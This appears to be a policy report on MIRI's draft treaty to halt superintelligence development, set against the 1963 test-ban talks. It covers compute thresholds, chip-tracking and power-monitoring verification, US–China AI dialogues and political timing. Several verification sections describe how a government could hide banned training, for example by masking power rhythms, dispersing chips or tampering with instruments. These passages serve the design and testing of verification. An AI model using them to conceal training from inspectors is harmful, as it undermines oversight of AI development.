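The two versions differ on whether a government can veto an inspection, an issue that also divided the test ban negotiators in Geneva. The book's version lets a majority of the council approve a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The November version requires consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Both governments would still gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body collects, and a refusal would look suspicious. But Western governments in 1962 also had good intelligence, and they still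 insisted on compulsory inspection of underground tests.

Other countries would have little say over amendments, which take effect as soon as the council members agree and could bind a party that had opposed them. The 1963 treaty requires a majority of all the parties to approve an amendment. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", but their draft article contains no such requirement.

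### The fifteen articles and their models

MIRI's *Summary* goes through the agreement article by article. The table combines it with the full text.

| Article | Main content | Precedents the authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | No party develops superintelligence or permits work towards it | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| II. Definitions | Thresholds for training compute and groups of chips | None |
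| III. Institutions | The council and the technical body | IAEA board; American–Soviet missile treaties |
| IV. Training | A cap, and approval of smaller runs | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974; Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 |
| V. Existing chips | Parties move them to declared sites within 120 days | START I, 1991 |
| VI. New chips | Tracking from the factory; sales to non-members normally refused | Missile factory monitoring under the 1987 INF Treaty; export controls |
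| VII. Use of chips | Continuous checks at declared sites | IAEA cameras; sharing of missile test data under START I |
| VIII. Research | Bans or controls on work that would advance AI or weaken verification | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 |
| IX. Checks on research | Interviews, job monitoring and auditors inside organisations | A centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work |
| X. Information | Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention; Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
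| XI. Disputes | Clarification within five days, then a council decision | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII. Protective actions | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force | UN Charter; strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 |
| XIII. Reviews | Tests of new models, used to adjust the limits | START I; IAEA reports |
| XIV. Revision | Amendments by the council; a conference every three years | NPT; Chemical Weapons Convention |
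| XV. Withdrawal | Unlimited duration; 12 months' notice to leave | Chemical Weapons Convention |

Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Chip declarations and inspections closely resemble measures in arms control treaties. For the ban on research, however, Scher and colleagues cite no treaty, only American secrecy and export laws, wartime intelligence operations and voluntary guidelines that biologists adopted in 1975.

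### Limits on training and chips

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and additional training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could therefore stop the other's runs in this range. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

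The cap is low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by MIRI's count about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty also set limits that forced governments to scrap ships they already had. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and treats this uncertainty as a reason for caution.

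A second limit would require any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to go to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Private companies could keep owning their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

The authors chose sixteen by working out what someone could do with an undeclared group of that size. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips kept half busy, sixteen of them perform about

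16 × 2 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that speed, a run would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

The limit on retraining existing models is easier to break. By the same calculation, the owner of a legal, undeclared group of sixteen chips could download a powerful model and retrain it past the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues suggest that eight chips might eventually be a better cutoff, but that would only double the time. They also concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

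The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements and found them divided on the role of training compute. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds argued that nobody could enforce a low enough limit if someone could build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. Governments would then need a plan that did not depend on compute limits. Scher and colleagues partly agree, since they do not expect compute limits to hold without restrictions on research.

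### Limits on research

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, because researchers keep finding better training methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gave roughly two years' worth of improvement by itself.

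Article VIII therefore restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "banned" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

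These categories are hard to apply. A method for training a medical model on less data might also help someone train a general one, and the draft leaves such cases to the technical body. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check such restrictions but takes no position on where the boundary should be. A negotiator would need much more text to know what a government was giving up. The August 1962 draft had a similar gap. Nobody had tabled its annex on peaceful explosions, and in Moscow Harriman traded away the article on them.

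A research ban might also delay the solution the halt is meant to allow time for. Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, may go faster with more capable models to study and use as assistants. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the hard problems and may not be trustworthy enough to try. They accept that a shorter pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a text that permits a long one.

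They also answer the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, by arguing that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply compares the agreement with an unrestricted race, so it is less convincing when the alternative is a treaty that limits training but does not monitor scientists.

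### Force and withdrawal

Article XII allows a party to sabotage, seize or attack AI hardware if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The target could be a country that never joined the treaty. The party must first try measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. It must also publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

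Abecassis and co-authors put this in writing because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive alliance of former rivals against a common threat. Countries outside the alliance would have reason to see it as two powerful states authorising themselves to bomb others' data centres. The council is supposed to review each attack, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

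The withdrawal article uses language from the 1963 Moscow talks. A party may leave, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. Later arms control treaties used the same formula, and Scher and colleagues cite the version in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The consequences of withdrawing are much harsher than anything in the 1963 treaty. During the 12-month notice period, the departing country must hand over or disable all its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. The August 1962 draft only slowed withdrawal, and the Soviet Union rejected even that.

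Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. Finke considers a case where a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so a member would need to leave within that time to stay ahead. Under the MIRI draft, leaving would not help the member, because it would no longer have the chips.

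Finke also wants the limits to expire after five years, with a possible two-year extension, unless the parties have agreed on conditions for relaxing them. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary, including a consensus that alignment methods work, but the treaty's articles contain none. This omission is normal, since none of the treaties Finke surveyed defines conditions for ending the treaty altogether, but it may matter more here because governments would be giving up economic benefits for an unknown period.

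*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt an unlimited term. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one example from Gan's model, cooperation holds only through month 18.9, though that figure depends on the example's assumptions. Article VI of the MIRI draft would let the council limit chip production, which could slow that growth, but the limit is optional and the two governments would have to agree on it.

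### Doubts about a halt

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds the book's case for the danger much more developed than its case that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues fill part of this gap by comparing their plan with alternatives such as licensing, better defences and a later pause. Their main argument for acting early is that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system.

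The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a pause would fail because no one could verify it and knowledge that has spread "cannot be uninvented". It proposes that governments instead control the most dangerous uses of AI. The MIRI draft relies mainly on controlling chips, which are easier to control than knowledge. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of those chips. MIRI has also published a reply to the objection that countries would cheat in secret. The verification studies examine whether checks on compliance would work.

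### Conditional treaties and binding law

Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a different design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Governments would agree in advance to pause AI development if their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, found the risks unacceptable. The group first proposed the treaty in a 2024 Time article, and Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set it out in a March 2025 paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

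A conditional treaty might be easier to sign, because governments would give up little until the warning came. But the institutes would have to decide how much risk was acceptable, as the scientists of 1958 ended up doing for their governments. An institute would probably face strong pressure not to make a finding that would shut down its own country's AI industry.

Other groups have published less developed texts. The campaign group PauseAI lists what a treaty should contain, including an international agency and a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP unless developers can guarantee safety. *The A.I. Accords* (2026) is a model text on human rights, peace and security, offered for public debate.

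The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. It requires states that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit training or provide for inspections of chips or data centres. It also excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out systems still in development. The United States has signed it, but China took no part in negotiating it.

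The Chinese government set out its principles in a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, but neither is a treaty draft. In 2024, the American and Chinese governments agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement on a narrow point. The Paris Call of November 2026 is not binding either, and neither government signed it.

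### The MIRI draft and the August 1962 draft

| | August 1962 draft | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four pages, six articles | Fifteen articles; over fifty pages with commentary and appendices |
| Authors | American and British officials | Four researchers at a private organisation |
| Government approval | Senior American officials cleared it | None |
| Status | Tabled draft | Private draft |
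| Answer from the other side | Soviet rejection the next day, with reasons | None known |
| Technical numbers | None in the basic ban | At least six, including three compute thresholds |
| Verification | Each country's own instruments | Inspectors, chip monitoring, interviews and national intelligence |
| Missing parts | Annex on peaceful explosions; date for testing to stop | Several technical annexes; rules for joining and entry into force |

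The lack of a response from governments matters as much as the lack of approval. By the time Harriman reached Moscow, the Americans had heard the Soviet objections to a three-environment ban and knew which objection Khrushchev had dropped. Nobody knows which of the agreement's fifteen articles Washington or Beijing would refuse. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the agreement in July, but academic publication does not help with this.

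The MIRI draft is closer in content to the long treaty that the Western governments proposed in April 1961. Most of the draft's articles depend on the council and the technical body, just as the articles agreed in Geneva depended on the control organisation. If either government rejected these institutions, much of the text would be of little use.

The numbers would also be hard to negotiate. Like the seismic limit of 1960, they could turn out stricter or looser than either side expected, and the paper describes them as guesses that need more study. The draft would let the director-general change the main limits for thirty days in an emergency. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but governments would have to sign without knowing what the limits might later be.

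Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the text is unfinished, and they expect governments to split it into several agreements and have their own experts redraft it. In the notes to the earlier version, MIRI admits to being "not well-versed in international law", and elsewhere it says it may have made "some foolish mistakes". Scher and colleagues believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but saw no political will to adopt it.

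Some of the missing parts are routine for treaty lawyers but could still cause trouble. None of the fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, although several deadlines run from the day the agreement takes effect. The status of Taiwan, which held up the initialling in 1963, would matter far more in an AI agreement because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

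MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement "from a standing start", though it thinks a crisis or near miss might prompt rapid action. Scher and colleagues outline smaller steps that could come first: a promise not to start AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, secure communication channels between officials, and advance notice of large training runs. These steps are closer to the hotline and the three-environment ban because they require less of each government. But they appear only as bullet points in an appendix, so a government that wanted to begin with them would have to write the articles itself.

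## Verification studies and expert talks for AI

Governments that agreed to the limits in the MIRI draft would have to check whether computers in other countries were training AI models, and how large the models were. Inspectors could start using a few of the proposed methods now, but most of the technical ones exist only as designs or small experiments. American and Chinese officials discussed AI several times in 2026 but announced no joint technical findings on verification.

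Most verification proposals begin with the hardware because a training run, unlike a nuclear test in the atmosphere, leaves no debris for other countries to collect. Scher and colleagues consider focusing on hardware practical because AI chips are specialised and expensive, and developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them.

Two surveys cover most of the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, examines how the United States and China could check on each other if a well-resourced government was trying to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews. In its account, inspectors would have to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips are what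 the operator claims and that nobody is using chips for undeclared work, in known or hidden data centres.

| Step | What inspectors observe | How a government could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate data centres | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Spread the chips over many small sites | Exists, but unreliable alone |
| Count chips | Chips on site, camera footage | Smuggle chips or leave them off the declaration | Possible now with access; remote checks are only proposed |
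| Record what chips compute | Billing records, power use, network traffic, the chips' own logs | Disguise training as permitted work, or tamper with the instruments | Billing records exist; power monitoring is experimental; network taps need development |
| Re-run samples of declared work | Whether a repeated calculation gives the declared result | Leave work out, or prepare false data that passes | Proposed; needs a data centre that both sides trust |
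| Inspect sites and interview staff | Equipment, records, inconsistent answers | Finish before the visit, or lie | Possible now |
| Protect whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Use a few loyal people, or threaten them | Possible now; effectiveness unknown |

### Finding and counting the chips

Satellite images and public records can reveal large data centres, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips. They think secret data centres may be difficult to detect, and expect better methods of distributed training to let many small sites work together as one large one. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory.

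For chips already in use, inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. But a government could leave out of its declaration chips that it had bought or smuggled earlier. Intelligence agencies would have to look for these by comparing supply records with reported holdings and power use.

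A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it messages, and it would sign its replies with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than about 150 kilometres away. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, and the operator would reveal only roughly where the chip was. But anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this.

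### Recording what the chips do

Under the MIRI draft, a data centre could legally run existing models for users (inference). The same chips could also train a banned model, so inspectors would need some record of what the chips were doing.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already collect much of this for commercial reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes their data on chip types, hours of use, network traffic and power as the most immediately available form of monitoring. Software trained on similar measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The software is less accurate when a developer spreads training over several providers, and inspectors could not tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. A government that wanted to cheat could also order a company to falsify its records, so inspectors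 would want instruments of their own.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power use would reveal much about what a determined cheat was doing. Later experiments are more encouraging. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate, exchange results and start again in step, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

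They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that defeated the software was varying the work in each step so much that the rhythm became hard to follow. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of measurements still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

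In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a similar idea on real chips, using a sensor that measures the electric current supplied to them. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and trained software to recognise permitted work. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated prohibited training with permitted work, the software detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

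The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if this rate held, a data centre with a hundred such monitors would produce about 270 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need a rule for deciding which to investigate, much as test ban negotiators did for unexplained tremors. The software can also miss training without giving any warning if the operator was secretly training a model while the software was learning what permitted work looks like.

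Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation was done, which is what a limit of 10^24 FLOP depends on. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden computation that such readings could not rule out. In the worst case, on Nvidia's A100 chips, this amount was larger than the machine's declared capacity. Under stricter conditions, including a right to re-run the declared work, it fell to about 6% in the best case.

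*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a network tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world to record the data itself. Inspectors would receive only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. A hash does not reveal the data, but almost any change to the data produces a different hash, so inspectors could detect if the operator later showed them an altered version. The operator would want proof that the device did not leak the operator's models or code, and the inspectors would want proof that nobody could hide information in the traffic. The proposed device should fit existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. It would not record data passing between chips inside the building, which would require additional taps.

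Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable devices as an open problem.

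Governments could also make training physically harder. Under one plan, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but would have a very slow connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to join a larger training run efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to anyone's code.

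### Re-running declared work

An operator would keep a record of what its chips had computed, along with the programs, the data and saved copies of each model at different stages of training. Inspectors would pick parts of this work at random, repeat the calculation from one saved copy to the next and check whether the results matched. Neither government would want to send its models to a data centre controlled by the other, so they would need a small one that both considered secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

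The inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If the operator had falsified 1% of the stretches and the inspectors re-ran n of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.99^n,

which is 95% when n is about 300. This assumes that a falsified stretch always fails the test. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and Baker and colleagues ask for research on detecting code and data that someone has designed to pass. Chips also don't always produce exactly the same output twice, so inspectors would have to distinguish harmless differences from false entries.

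Re-running declared work cannot reveal work that the operator left out of the register. To show that nothing is missing, inspectors have to establish that the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done. They would therefore still need a reliable count of the chips and an independent estimate, based on power readings, of how heavily the chips had been used.

### Inspectors, staff and spies

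Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a government that cannot yet trust a remote location check can send someone to count the chips. Baker and colleagues also think methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

They describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well the programmes would work. A secret project might need only a few loyal people, and a government could threaten anyone who considered reporting it. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well those people can lie. Better lie detection might help, but governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, though other countries may have no way to confirm the agencies' findings.

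### How often inspectors would have to check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud company could calculate the computation used by each customer:

computation = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Rearranging the formula gives the time a group of chips needs to reach a limit:

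time = limit ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × number of chips).

At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. A thousand of them would reach the MIRI draft's main limit in

10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 1,000) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or 11.7 days.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP, where approval becomes necessary | Time to 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins |
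|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

If the chips achieved only 25% of their peak speed, all these times would double. Even then, inspectors who relied on visits would have to return about every three weeks to catch a run on 1,000 chips before it finished, and about every two days to catch one on 10,000 chips. At large sites they would need instruments that record continuously, and they would visit mainly to check those instruments.

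The same paper proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computation to the American export control office twice a year. That may be often enough for export rules, but in six months about 64 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP at the original 50% utilisation. The office would learn of the run only after it was over, when the developer could already have copied the finished model's files to another site.

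The records would also have to be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in a year, so a banned run would use only 0.32% of their yearly capacity. If the operator falsified only that share of the register, inspectors would have to re-run more than 900 stretches, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of finding a falsified one. If power readings left 6% of the capacity unexplained, the operator could use that 6% to finish a banned run in about 20 days. The 6% comes from measurements on A100s and may not apply to a large site full of H100s, but it would have to be much lower for power readings to be sufficient.

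Slow outside connections would not enforce this limit either, because a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 91 days without exchanging data with other groups.

Much of the difficulty comes from the low limit in the MIRI draft. Baker and colleagues focused on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to keep inspectors from intruding on smaller projects. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10^25 operations, ten times that limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Baker study in support of their monitoring plan, along with Scher and Thiergart's survey and a 2025 study by Harack and others. But their limit would require governments to apply the methods to much smaller projects than Baker and colleagues had in mind.

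### Lead times and attempts to cheat

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, if they had strong political will and the monitored countries cooperated. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research first. These conclusions are compatible because inspectors with enough access need less technology. But a government that wanted an agreement soon would have to let foreigners into data centres it considered vital to its security, and the Soviet government refused similar access in 1963.

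Baker and colleagues expect that governments could probably get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already listed such exercises as future work. The power experiments of 2026 are a start, since they included attempts to hide training, but the same researchers designed the detectors and chose the evasion methods. AI monitoring needs critics as motivated as the test ban's opponents, who looked for ways to hide explosions.

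### The US–China talks up to December 2026

American and Chinese officials first held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

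This time the two governments handled AI mainly through their trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University called this practical because the negotiators already met often, and predicted that they would concentrate on export controls and AI model governance. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to *China,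 US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that Friday, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both and gave November as the date of the next round. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

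Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The hotline memorandum did not define an emergency either, but it was much more specific about delivery and equipment.

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue there to share methods for testing AI models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Joint work on testing would be useful groundwork, but it would help governments judge how dangerous a model is rather than how much computation went into it. Governments would also need to know that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and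 Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code approved by both sides, but they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks on this promise, chip restrictions and trade, but mentions no joint work on testing and no way of checking the promise. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

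Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that, without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process." The results announced by the end of November fit that warning. No announced US–China meeting on AI has had a technical task as specific as the one governments gave the experts in 1958.

### Scientists' dialogues and the UN panel

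On 25 August 2026, Chinese officials and researchers met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing for a semi-official dialogue outside the formal negotiations. AI was one of several subjects on the agenda, along with political trust and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a joint statement from Venice in September 2024, they called for international funds to support independent research on AI safety and verification, including methods that would let governments check developers' claims about safety. Unlike the experts of 1958, who agreed on what particular instruments could detect, these scientists agreed only on what to study.

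In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members are to summarise existing research in annual reports without prescribing policy. They could assess the published work on verification, but unlike the Group of Scientific Experts, they have no mandate to design and test a monitoring system.

For now, a negotiator would have to rely largely on the two surveys and the experiments that followed. Researchers at American or British organisations wrote both surveys. A Chinese delegation would have as much reason to question their estimates as the Soviets had to question the American earthquake data in 1959.

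## Would preparing now make a fast AI agreement possible?

Preparing now could shorten drafting an AI agreement by weeks, and building a verification system by perhaps a year or more. It would do much less to shorten the kind of delay that was longest in 1963, the wait for both governments to want the same agreement. Governments faced an early test in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems. They responded with several declarations, none of which limited AI development.

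### Openings and ready ideas

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known account of short political openings. It draws on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy and on 23 case studies. In Kingdon's account, people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and political conditions change with elections and the public mood, all largely independently of one another. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift, and for a short time advocates can attach a proposal to the problem. Specialists usually need years to work out a proposal and get others used to it, so the advocates who succeed tend to have started early.

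The windows close when officials decide they have dealt with the problem, the news moves on, or a key person leaves office. Kingdon also found that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. More often it strengthens a worry people already had, as the missile crisis did for those who had been asking for a hotline.

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. When a crisis comes, he wrote, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought people like him should keep proposals available until then. For example, he argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and the main industrial countries adopted them twenty years later, when the system of fixed rates collapsed. But a currency floats as soon as its government stops defending a fixed rate, so adopting that idea required very little drafting.

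Kingdon and Friedman wrote mainly about decisions that one government can make alone. An arms control agreement needs at least two governments to be receptive at the same time. If Washington and Beijing were each receptive one month in ten, independently of each other, both would be receptive only one month in a hundred. A shock that frightened both governments would make that overlap more likely.

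Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who worked on the Arab–Israeli negotiations of the 1970s, argued in *We Need a Larger Theory of Negotiation* (1985) that persuading governments to commit to negotiating is often slower and harder than reaching agreement once they have started. Governments first have to define the problem in a way that makes negotiation seem useful, then decide to try it, and then arrange the talks.

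*Getting to the Table* (1989), edited by the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, examines this "prenegotiation" in trade, arms control and the Middle East. Governments use it to settle who will take part and which subjects to leave out, while they can still back out with few consequences. They may also benefit from it even if no formal talks follow, for example by reassuring allies or voters. A government's willingness to hold a dialogue is therefore weak evidence that it wants an agreement.

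Some writers on AI argue for preparation in much the same terms. One objection to MIRI's draft is that governments lack the political will for it. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". It thinks a crisis, public support for regulation, or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers might change governments' minds. Supporters of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty want governments to decide in advance how they would respond to a warning.

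William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a further reason in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, which would leave institutions much less time to deliberate about each new problem. If they are right, a delay of a few months would matter more than it did in 1963.

### Where the time goes

In four of the agreements that followed a shock, governments spent less than a fifth of the time negotiating the text.

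| Agreement | Days from shock to agreement | Days of talks on the text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | 270 | 10 | 4% |
| Hotline, 1963 | 235 | 45 | 19% |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | 153 | 25 | 16% |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | 24 | 3 | 13% |

These shares are small partly because the negotiators had groundwork, so they don't prove that drafting is always quick. The comprehensive test ban treaty, for example, took more than two and a half years to negotiate. But the shares do limit how much time an even better text could have saved. For the 1963 test ban, 247 of the 270 days had passed before Khrushchev offered to sign a three-environment ban, which left 23 days that a better text could have shortened.

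An AI agreement would involve six kinds of delay, and preparation would affect them very differently.

| Stage | What people could do now | What would still take time after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to negotiate | Keep officials in contact; make a standing offer | Leaders in both capitals have to want an agreement |
| Agreeing on technical facts | Run joint trials of monitoring methods | Updating the findings for new chips and models |
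| Drafting | Write articles for agreements of several sizes | Bargaining over numbers and exceptions |
| Clearing positions at home | Have ministries argue over a text in advance | Opponents ask for something in return; new officials reopen old questions |
| Ratifying | Consult legislators; prepare changes to national law | Hearings and votes |
| Building verification | Design, attack and manufacture the devices; keep registers of chips | Installing devices and admitting inspectors |

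Outside researchers can do much of the drafting and some of the engineering. They can also predict government agencies' objections, but only officials can drop those objections and approve a government's position. In the United States, the Defense Department would ask how a limit on training would affect military AI, the Commerce Department would ask what would happen to its chip export controls, and the intelligence agencies would worry about letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

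Scientists from both countries need to establish the technical facts, since a Chinese delegation could dispute estimates made only in the West. Governments could run a joint trial without agreeing on any limit, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for seismic monitoring.

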